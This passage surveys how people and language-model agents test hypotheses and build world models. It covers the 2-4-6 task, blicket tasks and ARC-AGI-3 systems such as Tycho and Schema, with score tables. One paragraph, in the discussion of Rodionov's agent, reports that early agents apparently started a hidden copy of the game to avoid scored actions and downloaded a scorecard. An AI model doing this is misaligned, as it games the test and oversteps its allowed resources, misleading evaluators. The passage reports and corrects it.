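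Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that this label confuses two things. A positive test tries a case that the hypothesis says will fit, and a negative test tries a case that it says won't. Either kind can prove a hypothesis wrong. Which one does depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule, as their examples for the hypothesis "increasing by 2" show:

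| Hypothesis compared with the true rule | Example of a true rule | Tests that can refute the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Increasing numbers | Negative only (2-4-7 fits) |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Positive only (1-3-5 doesn't fit) |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Both (1-3-5 doesn't fit, 4-6-2 does) |
| No overlap | Impossible here, because 2-4-6 fits both | Both |
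| Identical | Increasing by 2 | None |

Wason had chosen a rule for which only negative tests work. A person who doesn't know the true rule can't tell which row of the table applies, but Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are often the better bet. Let $p$ be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and suppose the hypothesis covers the same share. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the chances that a positive and a negative test will refute the hypothesis, then

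$$z^+ = \frac{1-p}{p}\, z^-$$

A positive test tries a case that the hypothesis says fits the rule. If the hypothesis covers as many cases as the true rule does, and that is fewer than half of all cases, positive tests are more likely than negative ones to expose an error. For example, suppose 10 cells on a board of 100 respond to clicks, and a player suspects 10 cells but is right about only six. Clicking a suspected cell reveals an error four times in 10, while clicking any other cell reveals one four times in 90.

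The relative harm of different errors also matters. With a serious contagious disease, missing a case is worse than treating someone needlessly, so doctors should check people who don't have the disease according to the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha also describe a 1980 experiment in which Tweney and colleagues relabelled the answers in Wason's task, calling sets that fitted the rule "DAX" and all others "MED". Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests on each.

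### Language models and the 2-4-6 task

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a similar number game to eleven language models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Each starting set fitted four rules, including the hidden one, and a model had up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. With plain instructions, success rates over 80 games ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven ran more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it.

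The researchers then tried two prompts based on advice that had helped people. One told the model to pick a property of its last test and try the opposite, and the other used the DAX and MED labels. Across both prompts, the six reasoning models' average success rose from 42% to 56%. The models without reasoning did slightly better with the first prompt and slightly worse with the second, so the advice seems to help only a model that can work out how to apply it.

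A model can also succeed more often without running better tests. With plain instructions, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the ratio of tests that contradicted its hypothesis to tests that fit it fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the original puzzle with words, partly because that puzzle probably appears in models' training data. For example, a model might be given "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". It has 20 turns to find the broader category. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75 of 100 games. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without extended reasoning, solved 41, and GPT-5-Nano solved 12 despite using extended reasoning.

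Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Models that relied more on positive tests solved fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). Bertolazzi and colleagues built the games so that the first hypothesis would usually be too narrow, as in Wason's task, so this result doesn't show that positive testing is a poor strategy in general.

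Many failures came from proposing the wrong kind of rule, and testing cannot confirm the right rule if the model never considers it. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about spelling or other surface features, such as "all items start with the letter a".

### Blicket detectors

The blicket task comes from research on how children learn about causes. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Any one blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them at once. The learner chooses which objects to place on the machine to work out which are blickets and, in some versions, which rule applies.

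In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that language models did worse with AND rules than with OR rules, especially with eight objects instead of four. A comparison program that always took the action with the highest expected information gain solved both versions perfectly in a similar number of actions, so AND rules are not inherently harder to discover. Some models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, sometimes eliminated hypotheses more slowly than an agent acting at random.

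The models were also weak at interpreting evidence. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the program's observations, which were enough to determine the answer, all of them improved on AND rules, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. The amount of information a model gained predicted its success better than the number of different arrangements it tried.

GX-Chen and colleagues had the model list many distinct hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. When it listed enough hypotheses, the performance gap between AND and OR disappeared. The prompt to try opposites also helped in Jhaveri and colleagues' version of the task, raising the score of Qwen3-32B with reasoning from 57% to 86%.

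*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with adults on a task with four objects, two of them blickets. To succeed, a learner had to identify both the blickets and the rule. There were 51 adults and 24 trials per model for each rule.

| Learner | Solved, AND rule | Solved, OR rule | Average tests when successful, AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% | 11.2 |
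| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek (reasoning) | 33% | 100% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek (chat) | 4% | 46% | 12.0 |

On AND rules, GPT-5 did better than the average adult with slightly fewer tests, which none of the other five models did. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the best people, but they selected those people for having answered perfectly, so the average adult is the fairer comparison.

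The study also measured how much it matters that people choose their own tests. On AND rules, 69% of people who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% of them succeeded, so planning a test evidently doesn't help learners who never see its result.

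In blicket tasks, experimenters normally tell the learner which kinds of rule are possible. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) changed the rule partway through without warning that this could happen. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a monitor that checked for signs that a reliable rule had stopped working and then prompted the agent to investigate a rule change. This kept the agent from committing too early to the old rule. But the designers had written the idea of a rule change into the monitor, so the agent did not have to come up with that hypothesis itself.

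### What 160 replays showed

ARC-AGI-3 gives no list of possible rules, and its replays show where a model's theory of a game goes wrong. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation studied 160 replays and reasoning traces. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private set and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The analysis had five steps:

1. Download the records of every run by the two models on the public games.
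2. Write a correct strategy for each game.
3. Have the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the model's reasoning with that strategy and identify failures.
4. Look for patterns across games for each model, and then across the two models.
5. Have a person check the findings.

The most common failure was to notice an action's effect without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one key rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

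Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. In ls20, the player has to find the right combination of properties for a key. A resemblance like this can suggest a reasonable first hypothesis, but the models spent their actions testing for features of the familiar game that the new one didn't have.

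The third failure was winning a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character. This theory was wrong, but it was good enough to win that level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. In Klayman and Ha's terms, the first win was a positive test whose result fit both the right and the wrong theory.

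ARC Prize also found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. In cn04, for example, it spent the opening clicking around in pursuit of an imaginary timer and progress bar. GPT-5.5, by contrast, considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In ar25, it described the mirror effect at the centre of the game, then compared the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Both habits prevent learning, because Opus kept its theory when the evidence went against it and GPT-5.5 rarely turned a theory into a plan that could show it was wrong.

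The evidence for the contrast is weaker than the evidence for the individual examples. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default tests, so ARC Prize analysed runs in a separate "analysis mode" that prompts a model to describe how it interprets the game and what it plans to try. This prompt could encourage a model to list more interpretations. The official score came from the standard setup, so the traces and the score come from different runs. ARC Prize also does not report how often each of the three failures occurred, and all the replays come from the public games.

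The findings are also specific to these models and their harness. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher with the Standard harness, which shows that later models overcame much of the difficulty.

### OPINE-World's two ways of choosing tests

GPT-5.5 did far better inside OPINE-World, an agent that uses two methods to choose tests systematically. Courtis and colleagues built the agent around a language model that writes the game's rules as a program, which the agent can run to simulate moves.

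The first is goal-directed falsification. The agent uses its program to find a sequence of moves that should win the level, then plays it. If a prediction fails, the agent stops, collects a few more observations of the same kind and revises the program. Such a plan can only test objects and rules that are already in the program, so if the agent has never represented the idea of a switch, no plan will involve one.

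In the second way, exploration led by ontology error, the agent looks for gaps in its ontology, which is its vocabulary of object types, properties and relations. It counts the effects it has seen for each combination of object type, action and circumstances. Because the games are deterministic, different effects for the same combination suggest that the vocabulary is missing something.

Suppose the agent has pressed "right" ten times, and the player moved six times and stayed put four times. OPINE-World scores the uncertainty of such a group as

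$$u = 1 - \frac{s}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $s$ is how often the most common result occurred. Here $u = 1 - 6/11$, or 0.45. If the agent adds the property "there is a wall to the right", the group splits into six moves without a wall and four failures with one. The scores fall to 0.14 and 0.20, and they keep falling as consistent results accumulate. The agent can then spend its actions on groups that are still mixed or that it has hardly tested.

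Unlike expected information gain, this score doesn't require a list of rival rules. It shows where the current description fails, but not why. Mixed results can also come from hidden state, from two kinds of object sharing one label, or from confusing one object with another between frames, so the agent must check that a proposed distinction makes the results more predictable.

Courtis and colleagues ran OPINE-World on the 25 public games, with up to 2,000 actions per game:

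| System | RHAE | Levels completed (of 183) | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World with GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 176 | 21 |
| OPINE-World with Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 160 | 20 |
| The same with Opus 4.8, without the uncertainty counts | 58.2% | 126 | 12 |

On their own, GPT-5.5 scored 0.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. GPT-5.5's failure to commit to a theory was therefore not a fixed limit of the model. The system still scored 58.2% without the counts, so most of the improvement came from its other parts, including the program and the planner that searches it.

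The counts mainly helped the agent find evidence. In nine games where the two Opus versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system observed 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Both could explain nearly everything they observed (99.9% and 96.4%), but repeated sequences made up 14.4% of the reduced version's actions, compared with 6.0% of the full system's. In g50t, the reduced version completed no levels, while the full system completed all seven. Adding random actions instead was not enough to produce useful evidence and often disrupted good plans.

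OPINE-World also keeps notes in ordinary language on ideas too uncertain to put into the program. In ft09, where the player changes the colours of cells, it noted that grey might be a neutral target on levels with three colours. In a separate test on five games, the agent needed more actions per level without these notes. It had particular trouble with behaviour it had seen only a few times and could explain in several ways.

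Courtis and colleagues also compared OPINE-World with WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes rules as programs but needs a ready-made description of the objects. Both systems used the small model GPT-6 Luna and received the information WorldCoder requires. In a simple game with a key and a locked door, OPINE-World's first attempt took 1.06 times the minimum number of actions, and WorldCoder's took 2.45 times. But WorldCoder mastered a puzzle about pushing two boxes in 12 attempts, compared with about 17 for OPINE-World.

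The method depends on deterministic rules, because in a game with random events, mixed results would no longer show that the agent had missed something. It can also waste actions. In some ARC-AGI-3 games, OPINE-World investigated uncertainties that had nothing to do with winning, and Courtis and colleagues note that an agent often can't know in advance which uncertainties are relevant.

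## Inducing a world model from interaction

Testing rules one at a time leaves an agent with a list of facts. To plan, it needs to combine those facts into a world model that predicts the next state. The agent must use its log $\mathcal{D}_t$ of observations, actions and results to work out which objects exist, which variables describe them (including variables that never appear on the screen) and which rules change those variables. A good world model predicts transitions that the log doesn't contain, whereas a table that stored every past frame would reproduce the log perfectly but predict nothing new.

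Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, write a world model as a list of mechanisms, each with a condition and an effect:

$$\text{if } C_m(s_t, a_t) \text{ holds, then } s_{t+1}[V_m] = E_m(s_t, a_t)$$

The condition $C_m$ depends on the current state and action. When it holds, the mechanism sets the variables $V_m$ to the values that the effect $E_m$ specifies. Several mechanisms can apply at once, and together they determine the next state. Liu and colleagues counted 320 mechanisms that a player needs in order to finish the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, or about 13 per game.

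### Two programs that fit the same log

In the game bp35, a character moves among blocks under gravity that can point upwards. Liu and colleagues list four of its mechanisms:

- If the player presses "left" and the cell to the left is clear, the character moves one cell left.
- If the player presses "left" and a solid block is there, the character's horizontal position stays the same.
- If gravity points up and the cell above the character is clear, the character moves up.
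- If the player clicks a green support, the support disappears.

Suppose an agent that doesn't know these rules has seen three transitions:

| Action | Surroundings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Clear cell to the left, with a green block above that cell | The character moves one cell left |
| Left | Solid block to the left | Nothing changes |
| Click on the green block | The green block is directly above the character, with a solid block above it | The green block disappears and the character takes its place |

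Both of the following programs reproduce all three results:

```python
def gravity_program(world, action):
    if action == LEFT and world.clear_left():
        world.move_character(LEFT)
    if action.clicks(GREEN):
        world.remove(action.cell)
    while world.clear_above():
        world.move_character(UP)

def teleport_program(world, action):
    if action == LEFT and world.clear_left():
        world.move_character(LEFT)
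    if action.clicks(GREEN):
        world.remove(action.cell)
        world.place_character(action.cell)
```

The programs' predictions differ as soon as the agent clicks a green block on the far side of the level. The gravity program predicts that the block will disappear and the character will stay where it is, while the teleport program predicts that the character will jump across the level. Only the gravity program predicts that the character will rise if it walks under an open shaft. Opus 4.7 made this kind of mistake in ka59, where it won a level on the false assumption that clicks teleported its character.

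When many programs fit a log, a common way to choose is the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model $M$ with the smallest total

$$L(M) + L(\mathcal{D} \mid M)$$

$L(M)$ is the length of the program, and $L(\mathcal{D} \mid M)$ is the length of the extra information needed to reconstruct the log from the program. A table of past frames scores poorly because it is so long. But the gravity and teleport programs are about equally short and both explain the whole log, so only a further action can distinguish them.

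### Identifying an unknown machine by experiment

Edward Moore studied the general form of this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A Moore machine has a finite number of internal states. Each state produces one output, and the current state and the input determine the next state. The experimenter can choose inputs and observe outputs but can't see the internal states.

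Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine without a known limit on how many states it has. Some other machine would always have given the same outputs so far but will behave differently later. A known limit makes identification possible if the experimenter can get from any state to any other, but the experiment may be extremely long. For example, if a combination lock has five buttons and a six-press code, and every wrong press silently returns it to the start, the experimenter may have to try all $5^6 = 15{,}625$ codes. Games are easier to learn than locks because most of their rules have visible effects and apply to every object of the same kind.

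Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) showed how much a teacher helps. The learner may ask two kinds of question:

- What happens if I run this sequence of inputs from the start?
- Is this machine the right one? If not, the teacher supplies a counterexample, meaning a sequence for which the proposed machine gives the wrong result.

Angluin's algorithm, L*, keeps a table of input sequences and what follows them. If two sequences give different results when followed by the same inputs, they must have led to different states. Each counterexample forces the learner to recognise at least one more state, so it makes at most $n-1$ wrong proposals for a machine with $n$ states. The number of questions grows only polynomially with $n$ and the length of the longest counterexample. Because a counterexample reveals the code to the six-press lock, which has seven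 states, the learner makes at most six wrong proposals before it has the right machine.

An ARC-AGI-3 agent has no such teacher, and it cannot freely return to the start, because a RESET and the moves after it count towards the score. In 1993, Rivest and Schapire showed how to learn without resets by using a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine is in at the end, wherever it began. Their general method still needs a teacher to supply counterexamples, and it doesn't suit games in which a mistake can permanently close off part of the level.

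Without a teacher, an agent can find counterexamples only by acting on its predictions. Correct predictions don't confirm that its model is right, because they show only that it has found no error so far. *Tycho* cites a 2026 study by Menaged and colleagues in which frontier agents became unreliable at planning which questions to ask, combining evidence and forming hypotheses as the unknown machines grew larger.

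The agent may not need to identify the whole machine. *Tycho* treats each game as a Moore machine whose output is the grid, and derives a minimum requirement for the model. If some future sequence of actions would produce different results after two histories, the model must assign those histories different states, even if the screen looks the same. An agent that reconstructs its model's state from the current frame alone will therefore fail whenever something important is off-screen or invisible.

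The game tu93 has a hidden number of this kind. A bar of 64 cells shows how much of the move budget $M$ remains. After $n$ moves, the number of lit cells is

$$p_n = \text{round}\left(\frac{64\,(M-n)}{M}\right)$$

After one move the bar shows 63 cells, which is compatible with any budget from 43 to 127 moves. After two moves it shows 61, which narrows the range to between 43 and 51. The true budget is 50. Every budget from 43 to 51 fits the log, but each would end the level at a different move, so an agent planning a long route can't ignore the difference.

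### Neural simulators, theories and programs

World models differ in what they are made of, and this affects how much experience they require. In the Dreamer line of systems, which Hafner and colleagues began in 2020, the model is a neural network:

1. An encoder compresses each frame into a list of numbers, called the latent state.
2. A second network learns to predict the next latent state and the reward from the current latent state and the action.
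3. The agent practises inside this learned simulator, improving its choice of actions on imagined sequences.

This approach can handle camera images and continuous movement, which would be hard to describe with exact rules, but it needs a great deal of data. DreamerV3, from 2023, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples within 100 million steps. Even Atari 100k, a test for learners that use little data, allows 100,000 actions per game. The human baselines for the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games total 17,135 actions, or about 685 per game. After that many actions, a network that starts from scratch would barely have begun to learn, and its reward predictor would have no positive example until the agent completed a level.

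Theory-based models need less experience because they start with assumptions about what a game is. Tsividis and colleagues first described EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent) in 2021. It represents a game as a short theory that lists the kinds of object, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find theories that explain its observations, seeks out contacts between objects whose effects it hasn't seen, and plans by simulating the theory. On 90 simple video games, it learned about as quickly as people, while deep reinforcement learning needed far more play. However, EMPA received a list of objects instead of pixels, and its designers chose the language for its theories. It would fail on a game with a rule that this language can't express.

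Language models made it possible to write the world model in an ordinary programming language. WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) prompts a language model to write a Python program that reproduces every transition seen so far and predicts that some plan would earn the reward. The agent then tries the plan, which either succeeds or produces a counterexample that the language model can use to repair the program. Requiring the program to predict a successful plan makes the agent explore, because a program that predicted failure for every plan would give the agent no reason to act.

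A single large program is hard to repair, because changing one rule can break others. PoE-World (Piriyakulkij and colleagues, 2025) instead combines many small programs, which its designers call experts. Each covers one regularity, such as a character falling when nothing is beneath it. The system multiplies their predictions:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \propto \prod_i p_i(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)^{w_i}$$

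PoE-World learns the weights $w_i$ from data, so an expert that predicts badly gets less weight. Because the experts return probabilities, it can also model random events. It learned usable models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a small number of observations. Like WorldCoder and EMPA, it starts from objects that another component has already identified. In ARC-AGI-3 the agent also has to find the objects.

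### How three agents write a game as a program

Several ARC-AGI-3 systems from 2026 combine a coding agent (a language model that can edit and run files) with an executable world model (a program that predicts the next state). Among them, OPINE-World, Rodionov's agent from May, Schema and Tycho each organise the work differently.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gives OpenAI's coding agent Codex a workspace with three nearly empty files. One is for the transition rules, one for converting a frame into a state and back, and one for a planner. The files specify the required functions, but Codex decides what the objects are and writes the rules. A simple controller starts the game and sends standard prompts when the agent finishes a level, loses or gets stuck.

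Schema divides learning a world model into two tasks, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In state grounding, the agent decides which parts of the grid form objects and which of their properties and relations to track. In mechanism discovery, it finds how an action changes that state and writes the rule as code. The resulting descriptions can be very exact. Liu and colleagues found that Schema with GPT-5.6 Sol recorded one movement in the game g50t as six pixels downwards.

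Tycho's programs have four required functions:

- `init_state` builds a starting state from a level's first frame.
- `transition` applies an action to that state.
- `render` draws the state as a grid.
- `outcome` classifies the state as ongoing, won or lost.

Levels differ in their starting state but share the other three functions, so the agent can use a rule learned on level one in level two. Tycho doesn't require the state to be a list of objects. For the painting game cd82, the agent stored a small canvas, the position and direction of each paint dropper, the selected colour and the target picture. For one level of tu93, it reduced the 64 by 64 grid to a map of 9 by 13 rooms.

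A Tycho program may also leave cells blank when the agent doesn't know what they will show. On that level of tu93, the program left out the bar showing remaining moves, which the agent was unsure about, and predicted the other 98% of the screen. That was still enough to find a winning route. The system reports how much of the screen each program predicts, so a program can't look accurate by predicting very little.

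### Replay, planning and revision

All three systems check a program by running it from a level's first frame with the logged actions and comparing its predictions with what happened. Rodionov's verifier requires the program to reproduce the recorded observations from earlier attempts. A separate check runs the planner on levels the agent has already solved and tests whether the plan reaches a win inside the program. According to *Tycho*, Schema replays its full history after a change and plans only with programs that pass.

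Tycho replays the most recent attempt at each level. It counts a transition if the screen changed or if the program wrongly predicted a change. Correctly predicting that nothing will happen earns no credit, since an agent could otherwise raise its accuracy by bumping into walls. Tycho checks wins and losses separately, because a program can predict every movement correctly and still encode the wrong goal.

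Once a program passes replay, the agent can search it for a winning sequence. In Rodionov's system, a plan executor then makes each move in both the program and the real game. If the two frames differ, it stops and saves the mismatch for the agent to study. Schema similarly cancels a queue of planned actions when a prediction fails. The first version of Tycho showed the agent the next step of a plan only while the screen matched the predicted frame. Its planner gets its starting state by replaying the level so far, which preserves variables that the current screen doesn't show.

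Opus 4.7 scored zero on the game cd82 on its own. Tycho played the same game with Opus 4.8, and by the start of the fifth level its program reproduced all 38 transitions it had to match from earlier levels. The program then found a sequence of 13 actions that would paint the target picture, and the agent used it to win the level at the first attempt.

When a prediction fails, the agent has to find the faulty rule. In the last level of tu93, Tycho's program predicted that the character could safely enter an orange patrol's cell because the patrol would move away. The move was safe, but the animation showed the patrol exploding. The agent added a rule that approaching a patrol from the side destroys it, and the revised program matched all 168 recorded transitions. A search through 33 states then found a 12-step route to the goal, and the agent followed it to the end.

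An agent can also discover a mistake in its model without a failed prediction. In ka59, Tycho with GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that every piston extends downwards. Its program searched all 6,888 states it could reach on level six and found no way to win. Since every level has a solution, the program had to contain a mistake. The agent guessed that a piston extends away from the surface that holds it, so one attached to the floor would push up. The first move of the new plan showed that the pistons faced the predicted way, and the twelfth showed that one could carry a piece upwards. The agent finished in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

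Rodionov's agent also revises programs that haven't failed. The controller regularly prompts it to replace special cases with shared rules, as a practical substitute for minimising description length. A program with the rule "on level three, red blocks stop the character" fits the log, but the rule "solid blocks stop the character" is more likely to hold on level four.

A coding agent may also find a better simulator than it can write, such as a second copy of the game. In an early test setup, Rodionov found that one agent had apparently started such a copy to try out moves without using scored actions. Another had apparently downloaded a scorecard or similar material for the game dc22. He blocked both routes before the runs he reports and discarded the earlier results.

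All the scores below come from the 25 public games:

| System | Language model | RHAE | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodionov's agent | GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 8 |
| Rodionov's agent | GPT-5.5 | 58.1% | 15 |
| Schema | GPT-5.6 Sol, better of two runs on weak games | 95.4% | not given |
| Schema | Opus 4.8, with Fable 5 as a second try on weak games | 99.0% | not given |
| Tycho | Opus 4.8 | 88.5% | 21 |
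| Tycho | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 25 |
| Tycho | Opus 5 | 100% | 25 |

Schema's scores aren't directly comparable with the others because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80%, using a different model or more reasoning, and kept the better result. This could raise a score but never lower it. Each of Tycho's perfect scores comes from a single run.

Rodionov's results were also uneven. On ft09, the agent scored 100% with GPT-5.4 but only 57.8% with the stronger GPT-5.5. On bp35, it completed five of nine levels with GPT-5.5, but used 1,195 actions on them and scored 4.4%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong program and keeps refining it instead of considering another. He suggests having several agents build rival programs while only one of them acts.

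### Accurate models and good play

A more accurate world model doesn't necessarily make an agent play better. *Tycho* compares four policies for using a world model, all with Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games. Under direct reasoning, the agent had the same log and tools but didn't have to write a world model. The other three policies differed in who wrote the world-model program and when. The accuracy column gives the share of screen changes that the program predicted correctly before the agent moved.

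| Policy | RHAE | Levels completed (of 183) | Prediction accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | 79.1% | 157 | no model | $6,110 |
| The acting agent edits the model when it wants to | 85.4% | 162 | 13.9% | $7,660 |
| A separate builder edits it when the agent asks | 88.5% | 166 | 16.2% | $6,510 |
| A builder repairs it automatically after a failed check | 83.1% | 162 | 88.1% | $9,020 |

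Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs but the lowest score of the three policies that used a model. Their ranking is uncertain because each had only one run per game. When Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, who built Tycho, resampled the games, the on-request builder's advantage over automatic repair ranged from −6.7 to 16.4 points. Automatic repair also used up its allowance of language-model calls in five games, so its lower score may partly reflect how many calls the constant repairs used.

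An agent can have an accurate model and still play badly. In sk48, the on-request builder repeatedly reported that its program reproduced the observed movements exactly, but the agent didn't know the goal. It planned for one guessed goal after another and used 314 actions without completing a level. Some tests, such as AutumnBench, therefore measure prediction and planning separately.

The opposite also happens, because a program can be wrong about most of the screen but right about the next few moves. *Tycho*'s accuracy measure requires every predicted cell to match, so one wrongly drawn counter makes the whole prediction fail. An agent may also use the program as scratch paper and plan in its own reasoning.

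### Whether an agent needs an explicit model

One argument for an explicit model is that the scoring rule doesn't count simulated moves. When two programs disagree, the agent can also look for a move whose outcome would show which one is wrong. Writing a program forces the agent to combine its observations, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often failed to do in ARC Prize's replays. An agent that has to predict the entire next frame is more likely to notice what it has missed.

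But maintaining a program takes time that the agent could spend on the game, and planning with a wrong program can lead it to choose bad actions. A strong language model may be able to keep the rules in its notes or reasoning and write a short script only when it needs one.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt, 2025) proves a theorem about any agent that can reach many different goals, including goals with long sequences of steps, nearly as reliably as the best possible agent. Such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to another. This seems to settle the question of whether such an agent needs a world model in favour of models.

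The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability $p$. The agent must choose between two goals for the next ten presses: "the door opens at most $r$ times" or "it opens more than $r$ times". Its first action shows which goal it chose. One can estimate $p$ by raising $r$ from 0 and noting where the agent switches. If it switches at 3, $p$ is about 0.3. With 1,000 presses the estimate becomes much finer, so agents that succeed at longer goals must contain more accurate models. The theorem gives no such guarantee for agents that pursue only one-step goals.

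This doesn't show that an agent has to write its model down, since the information may be spread over a network's weights or exist only in its reasoning. ARC Prize observed, for example, that GPT-6 Astra described games in its own symbolic shorthand. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and already performs well across a wide range of goals. An ARC-AGI-3 level has one goal, and an agent that had memorised the winning moves could reach it without any model. The theorem doesn't show how to learn a model from a few hundred actions. It implies that a generally capable agent is unlikely to manage without a predictive model, but it gives no reason to prefer a Python program to another form.

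The ablation study *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, which Rodionov carried out in June and July 2026, tests the value of the program directly. An ablation study compares versions of a system with and without particular parts. Rodionov built four versions of a simpler agent, each adding one requirement to the previous one:

1. Text: the agent describes the game's rules in a text file.
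2. Program: it must also maintain a world model and a planner as code.
3. Simplification: the controller also asks it to simplify the code after each level.
4. Verification: the agent also receives templates with fixed functions and tools that check the program against the log, and it must reproduce past frames exactly.

Each version played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 400 playthroughs. The mean RHAE scores were:

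| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring only a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. The full set of requirements always scored highest, beating text by about seven points on average, but it also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price. The language model affected the score much more than the version did. Averaged over all four versions, the score rose from 34% with the weaker model at lower effort to 73% with the stronger one at higher effort.

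Rodionov then compared the text and verification versions using GPT-5.6 Sol in a slightly improved setup. At extra high effort, verification scored 99.0% and completed every level, while text scored 92.3% and left five levels unfinished. At maximum effort, both completed all 183 levels, with verification scoring 98.8% in 7,758 actions and text scoring 96.0% in 10,111. The text version still used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135, at less than a third of the token cost of verification.

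Every version could run Python, so agents in the text version could still write a quick search program and throw it away. The study therefore tests only whether making the agent keep a complete simulator helps, not whether code is useful. It also can't isolate the effect of replay, because the verification version received templates and tools as well, and no version had verification without simplification. The reliance on single runs adds uncertainty. In one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 scored 4.8% at extra high effort, although it had scored 85.9% or more on the same game in another setting, and the text version scored 90.6%.

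The direct-reasoning result from *Tycho* supports the same conclusion. With the Standard harness, Opus 4.8 scored 4.8% on the public games. Tycho raised this to 79.1% without requiring a world model, by giving the agent a searchable log, persistent notes and tools. The executable model added at most another nine points, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system or from programs the agent wrote.

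An agent can also combine text and code without building a full simulator. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and tests its ideas with short batches of actions. The agent runs a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on one graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices, including how the team trained and ran the model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the files.

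By November 2026, scores on the public games could no longer distinguish the policies. Lehmann and colleagues repeated the Tycho comparison with two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They ran every combination of model and policy three times. All 16 combinations averaged at least 98.7%, including those with direct reasoning. The policies still differed in actions and cost. With GPT-6.2 Astra, automatic repair reduced total actions from 7,014 to 6,277 but raised the cost from $49 to $335. With Fable 5.2, it reduced actions from 8,301 to 7,050 and raised the cost from $142 to $460.

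The models also differed in whether they chose to build a simulator. Both GPT-6.2 models built one in every run that gave them the option. The two Claude models used the builder only once in 12 such runs, although they wrote their own search code. When the harness built and repaired a simulator for them, the Claude models used 6 to 14% fewer actions than with direct reasoning.

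## Inferring the goal from sparse feedback

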